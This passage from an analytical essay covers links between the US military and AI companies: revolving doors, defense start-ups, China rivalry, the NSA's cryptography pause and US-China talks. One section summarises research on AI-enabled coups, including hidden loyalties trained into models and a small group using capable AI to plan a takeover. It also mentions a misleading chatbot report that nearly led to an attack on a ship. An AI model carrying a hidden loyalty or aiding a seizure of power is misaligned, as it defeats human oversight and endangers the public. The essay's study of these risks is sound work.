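People have also moved from industry into government. Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in military contractors. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Michael Obadal went from Anduril to the Army's second-highest civilian post, and said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company.

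A few executives work for the tech industry and the military at the same time. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) reports that the Army made four of them lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit: Sankar, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had worked at Palantir and OpenAI. The Army says they will have no role in its contracts, but they will help guide its AI strategy, which could easily affect what it buys.

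Officials from Democratic administrations also take jobs in the AI industry. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) argues that such hires help the industry get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, went to OpenAI to lead its national security policy. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, took a similar job at Anthropic.

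Mecklin's claim to Responsible Statecraft that the study was the most direct explanation yet of "why the defense budget always goes up" is too strong, because the budget fell in the 1990s and Mecklin's map leaves out campaign contributions and the Pentagon's former employees. Older contractors also still hire far more former officials than newer ones do. *The revolving door for military lobbyists is stronger than ever* (Giorno, 2023) reports that at least 672 former officials, officers and members of Congress worked for the top 20 defense companies in 2022. Chhabra's connections did not keep Anthropic from being designated a supply chain risk, though connections to a previous administration may not help much.

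### Competition for the old contractors

Sankar argues that companies like his are the remedy for the military-industrial complex. His October 2024 essay "The Defense Reformation" blames the defense industry's decline on mergers among contractors after the Cold War. Five large firms now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money. Sankar wants the Pentagon to buy faster, with fewer rules and more competition, so that newcomers can end those firms' dominance.

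He has a point about the barriers, since Palantir had to sue in 2016 to win an Army contract. Since then, Palantir and Anduril have grown faster than almost all other large contractors, and Anduril's defense revenue has typically more than doubled each year.

It's less clear that the result will be a competitive market. Toh and Ayoub found that a handful of technology firms have received much of the military's AI spending so far, and that some start-ups rely on Palantir for key components. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one worth up to $10 billion. Even under Other Transactions, which Congress meant for outsiders, most of the money has gone to large traditional contractors, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" supplier is loose enough to include them. Weinberger and Panter (2026), in *The Pentagon-Silicon Complex and the Rise of the Neo-Primes*, discuss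 the prospect that the new firms will become the next dominant contractors. Glickman (2025), in *The War Over Defense Tech*, accuses Palantir and Anduril of threatening the foundations of the industrial policy they say they want to revive.

Competition would also not address part of Eisenhower's worry. Rival sellers might drive down the price of military AI while all telling the Pentagon it needs more.

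Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death* raises the opposite worry, that military money is changing technology companies. In a passage quoted by Reason, the investor Clayton Williams says that the drone companies he had five years ago hoped to make deliveries for Walmart, but now put the military first and get 90 percent of their revenue from it. Venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, so other start-ups have good reason to follow. This worry applies much more to small hardware firms than to the frontier labs, whose commercial sales are growing too fast for the Pentagon to matter much to their income.

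### Are AI experts the new elite?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, comes closest to the kind of expert Eisenhower seems to have meant. He praised Other Transactions before Congress in 2018 and recommended them the next year as chair of a Pentagon advisory board. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission called for more spending on military AI and faster adoption of it, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law. Meanwhile, Schmidt was investing in AI start-ups through his venture capital firm.

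The usual defense is that government needs people who understand the technology, and most of them work in the industry or invest in it. This is a good reason to consult Schmidt, but a weaker one for putting him in charge while he held investments in the industry. His recommendations may well have been sound, and both parties supported them. But Congress was relying on his judgment in a field it was poorly equipped to judge for itself.

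Another complaint is about experts who worry about AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics said the fellows were directing attention toward speculative catastrophes and away from present harms, and that the licensing rules favored by their backers would help the leading labs, some of which had ties to the foundation. Horizon denied pushing an agenda. These fellows don't sell weapons, but Eisenhower's second warning would apply to them if Congress had no other source of advice. Congress did have other sources, including another group of AI fellows whose funders included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Politico reported in December 2023.

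In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and Sacks thought Anthropic wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals. Anthropic, which had backed a California law on AI safety disclosures, replied that the law's main requirements exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's motives may be mixed, but if it was trying to capture the federal government, it failed badly.

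Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in defense technology, had more success. In 2026 the White House let him adjust an executive order on reviewing new AI models before he endorsed it. The final version is less strict than an earlier draft. It asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model before release but does not require them to.

These experts disagree so much that it is hard to describe them as a single elite. Schmidt wanted the military to adopt AI quickly, many of Horizon's backers feared disaster, Sacks thought such fears were a business strategy, and Khlaaf distrusts the labs' forecasts for other reasons. But public disagreement protects policy only if officials hear the different sides, as Eisenhower did on nuclear testing. The 15 people appointed to the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board in the summer of 2026 include Andreessen, the defense-technology investor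 Blake Masters, and Theo Wold of Palantir.

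## Does rivalry with China justify these ties, and what do they do to AI safety?

The usual defense of close ties starts with the threat from China's military. American intelligence officials believe that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has ordered its military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. If AI helps an army find targets and control drones, the side with worse AI could lose a war or fail to prevent one. Private companies build the best AI models, so the Pentagon has to buy from them or do without the best models.

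Chinese AI is easier to check than Soviet missiles were, because Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and test. That makes a second "missile gap" less likely, at least over what the models can do. A source told Reuters that some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind America's, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Outsiders will find it much harder to see how well China's army uses the models.

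### The duty to help

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have a moral obligation to help defend the country, because government money created Silicon Valley and American power has protected it ever since. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes their complaint that a generation of founders used lofty rhetoric "merely to build photo-sharing apps and chat interfaces".

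Karp and Zamiska also argue that deterrence now needs software. They expect AI that guides drones and picks targets to matter as much in this century as nuclear weapons did in the last, when the threat of unbearable destruction helped prevent another world war. They think America's rivals will build such AI weapons whatever American engineers decide. On this view, a refusal like the one by Google's staff over Project Maven weakens the United States without making the world more peaceful.

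The argument from deterrence is better than the argument from duty. Engineers may owe their country something without owing a particular government everything it asks for. Anthropic, for example, supplied the military while refusing two uses. But deterrence only works if the enemy knows what it faces, and a country can't show off its software the way it parades missiles, because that would help the enemy defeat the software. An enemy might therefore underestimate AI weapons and attack anyway.

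Karp and Zamiska have a commercial interest here, as does Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril. The Bulletin quotes Stephens as arguing that investment in defense technology helps deter unnecessary wars. The war in Ukraine, where both armies depend on drones, is better evidence than their claims. Frank Kendall, a critic of the Pentagon's looser purchasing methods, also thinks armies will adopt any technology that gives them an advantage.

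The Pentagon has a good case for buying AI from private companies. That case doesn't justify letting the sellers advise on how much to buy, or leaving auditors unable to find out what the Pentagon bought.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want the state to buy AI and also direct its development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought the labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that no start-up should control a technology that could decide wars. He suggested the labs might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed do, and did not expect outright nationalization.

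Aschenbrenner also argued that a secure lead would help with safety, because a country could spend some months of it making sure that its AI was under control, which it could not do in a close race. He had just founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered very little evidence that China was racing toward the same goal. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the recommendation in the press, was also a senior adviser to Karp at Palantir. The episode is uncomfortably close to the post-Sputnik hard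 sell that Herbert York described.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The paper argues that China would try to stop the United States from building a weapon that could dominate it. A giant data center in the desert is easy to spot, and China could steal the work, sabotage the model's training with a cyberattack, or, in an extreme case, bomb the site. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends keeping the standoff stable and competing in other ways, including by making more chips and drones in the United States.

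Schmidt had spent years urging the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and Scale AI sold to the Pentagon, which makes the case against a crash program more persuasive. But the proposed alternative relies on the threat of sabotage, and nobody has agreed on how much AI progress would justify it, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on an attack that everyone would recognize. A rival might also miss a breakthrough that came from a better training method rather than a larger data center.

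The Genesis Mission borrows the Manhattan Project's rhetoric but has a different purpose. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI could design experiments and help run them. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. By the end of December, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had signed agreements to take part. In February 2026 the department published 26 problems to work on, in fields such as fusion energy and nuclear security, and in March it offered research teams $293 million. The mission gives AI companies another government partner, but it doesn't put the state in charge of building frontier models.

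### How fused is China?

Advocates of closer ties often say that China already has them. Its policy of military-civil fusion is meant to share technology, people and resources between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The state opens military contracts to private firms, pays for joint laboratories and investment funds, and encourages arms makers to sell their inventions commercially. American officials have often said that this makes any Chinese company's technology available to the army.

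Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this description in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). They traced the idea to Mao. Under Deng Xiaoping, in the 1980s, arms factories turned to making consumer goods. Xi made fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to coordinate it, largely because earlier efforts had disappointed. Kania and Laskai found that the strategy was still largely an aspiration. State-owned arms makers dominated the market, and private firms struggled to enter it. Chinese planners studied the United States as their model, and in 2018 the military set up a team in Shenzhen that resembled the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley.

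*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides newer evidence. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. State-owned arms conglomerates and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded since 2010. Civilian universities won contracts too.

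The sample omits secret contracts, and an award doesn't prove that the product worked. Still, private firms seem to have made progress since Kania and Laskai wrote. China's army has to advertise for AI suppliers and choose among 1,560 of them, so it buys technology in much the way the Pentagon does. Overall, China looks more like a country that has begun to succeed in copying American practice than one with a fused system.

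China does have one clear advantage, because its government can compel companies to help it. A 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to assist intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine one suing the defense ministry as Anthropic sued the Pentagon. But compulsion doesn't guarantee good weapons. In 2023 Xi removed his defense minister, Li Shangfu, who had previously run military purchasing, and the Communist Party later expelled Li for bribery. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic moved the United States some way toward compulsion too.

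### Speed and testing

In a speech on November 7, 2025, Hegseth said he wanted "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant accepting a greater chance that a purchase fails or wastes money in order to reduce the chance that troops go into battle without what they need. His AI strategy of January 2026 applied the same reasoning to safety, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a model does what people intend. The strategy also called for the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. In 2025, Hegseth had already cut about half the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing.

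Hegseth has a point about delay, which can kill soldiers just as a faulty weapon can. Software is also easier to fix than an aircraft, and its users find faults that a laboratory would miss. The Pentagon has not abandoned testing either, since Judge Lin found that it tests each new Claude model before using it.

But people can fix a fault only after they notice it, and a misleading chatbot report nearly led the military to attack a ship. The two kinds of risk aren't really separate when a purchased system helps decide whom to attack. Frazier proposed that the military use only rigorously tested models, even if they are slightly less advanced, because AI weapons may interact in ways that nobody predicted. Long tests could use up the American lead over China, which is perhaps three months, but that matters less than it seems to because an army gains little from a newer model that its officers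 can't rely on.

### Fewer people to say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a different danger, that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI that does their work might not. A head of state could deploy military AI that is loyal to him personally. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into a model that many institutions then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover with skill that others couldn't match.

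A single national project would make the last of these easier, because it would put the strongest AI under one chain of command. Private control doesn't remove the danger, since a chief executive could plant a hidden loyalty too. Governments at least have courts, legislatures and inspectors general. It is probably safest to have several labs and let outsiders from more than one branch of government inspect their models.

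Davidson and his coauthors also want developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. That remedy is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, in which the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's trained refusals as a reason to doubt the supplier. A military can reasonably want equipment that works on command, but it also teaches its soldiers to disobey unlawful orders, and it hasn't settled what the equivalent should be for AI.

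### What only the state can do

The labs can't do some safety work alone. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that advises the government, set out five levels of protection for weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They concluded that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the top level, which is meant to stop the most capable foreign spies.

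The government also has knowledge that companies may not lawfully hold. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, worked with Anthropic on a filter that distinguishes dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests. Anthropic could hardly have checked the filter on its own, since the details that make an answer dangerous are secret.

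Above all, Congress can bind every company by law, including those that don't want to cooperate. The president's order on new models is voluntary, and a government that depends on the labs may hesitate to impose binding rules. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies because lawmakers thought the jobs conflicted. The Pentagon would have a similar conflict if it judged the safety of models it was in a hurry to use.

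### The cryptography pause

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and military networks with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government in 2026 that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

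This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, recounts a *New York Times* story that the agency asked both companies to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Two sources told Reuters that Google had paused as well. They said the NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding rules.

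On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers.

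In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the two companies said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and cited an argument against one by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

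Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed cooperation with the security agencies. She thought that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a weakness, but that they should not slow the research itself. People trust a code because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. Nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few labs, so a pause would mostly delay the defenders. Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a commercial interest share her view of open research.

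The best reply is that China might steal the work, which VandeHei lists among the fears of intelligence officials. A pause makes sense if the labs use it to improve their security, but less sense as a way to keep the knowledge from China for long. If Chinese labs are only about 90 days behind, they may soon find the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic expect that replacing even their own encryption will take until the first half of 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still thinks the government is right to make these decisions because its interest in encryption is so strong.

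Secrecy has made it hard for anyone else to judge. Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, had named no affected algorithm. Academic experts had mostly kept quiet, and he understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. The NSA was the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it, with some reason. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it, until hackers obtained its tool for doing so. Others then used the tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack. If the agency saw every AI discovery first, it would be tempted more often to keep flaws secret.

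VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of the cooperation but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". The examinations may well have prevented harm, and it is good practice to hide the details of an attack until people can defend against it, but it is harder to see why the rules should be secret. When Anthropic challenged the supply chain designation in court, the public could read both sides' arguments, but outsiders can't read the arguments over a private request.

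### Talks with Beijing

If the rivalry is the main reason for haste and secrecy, an agreement with China might ease both. Frazier wanted Washington to start from de-escalation and recalled that President Kennedy pursued a nuclear test ban within months of the Cuban missile crisis. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least according to their governments' statements afterward. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans must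 always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in writing.

Verification would be difficult even if they did. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests partly because they were harder to detect. Satellites can't show whether an officer considered a target or just approved what the software proposed. After a September summit, Washington announced a more modest measure, a channel for AI incidents, and each government will at least know whether the other answers.
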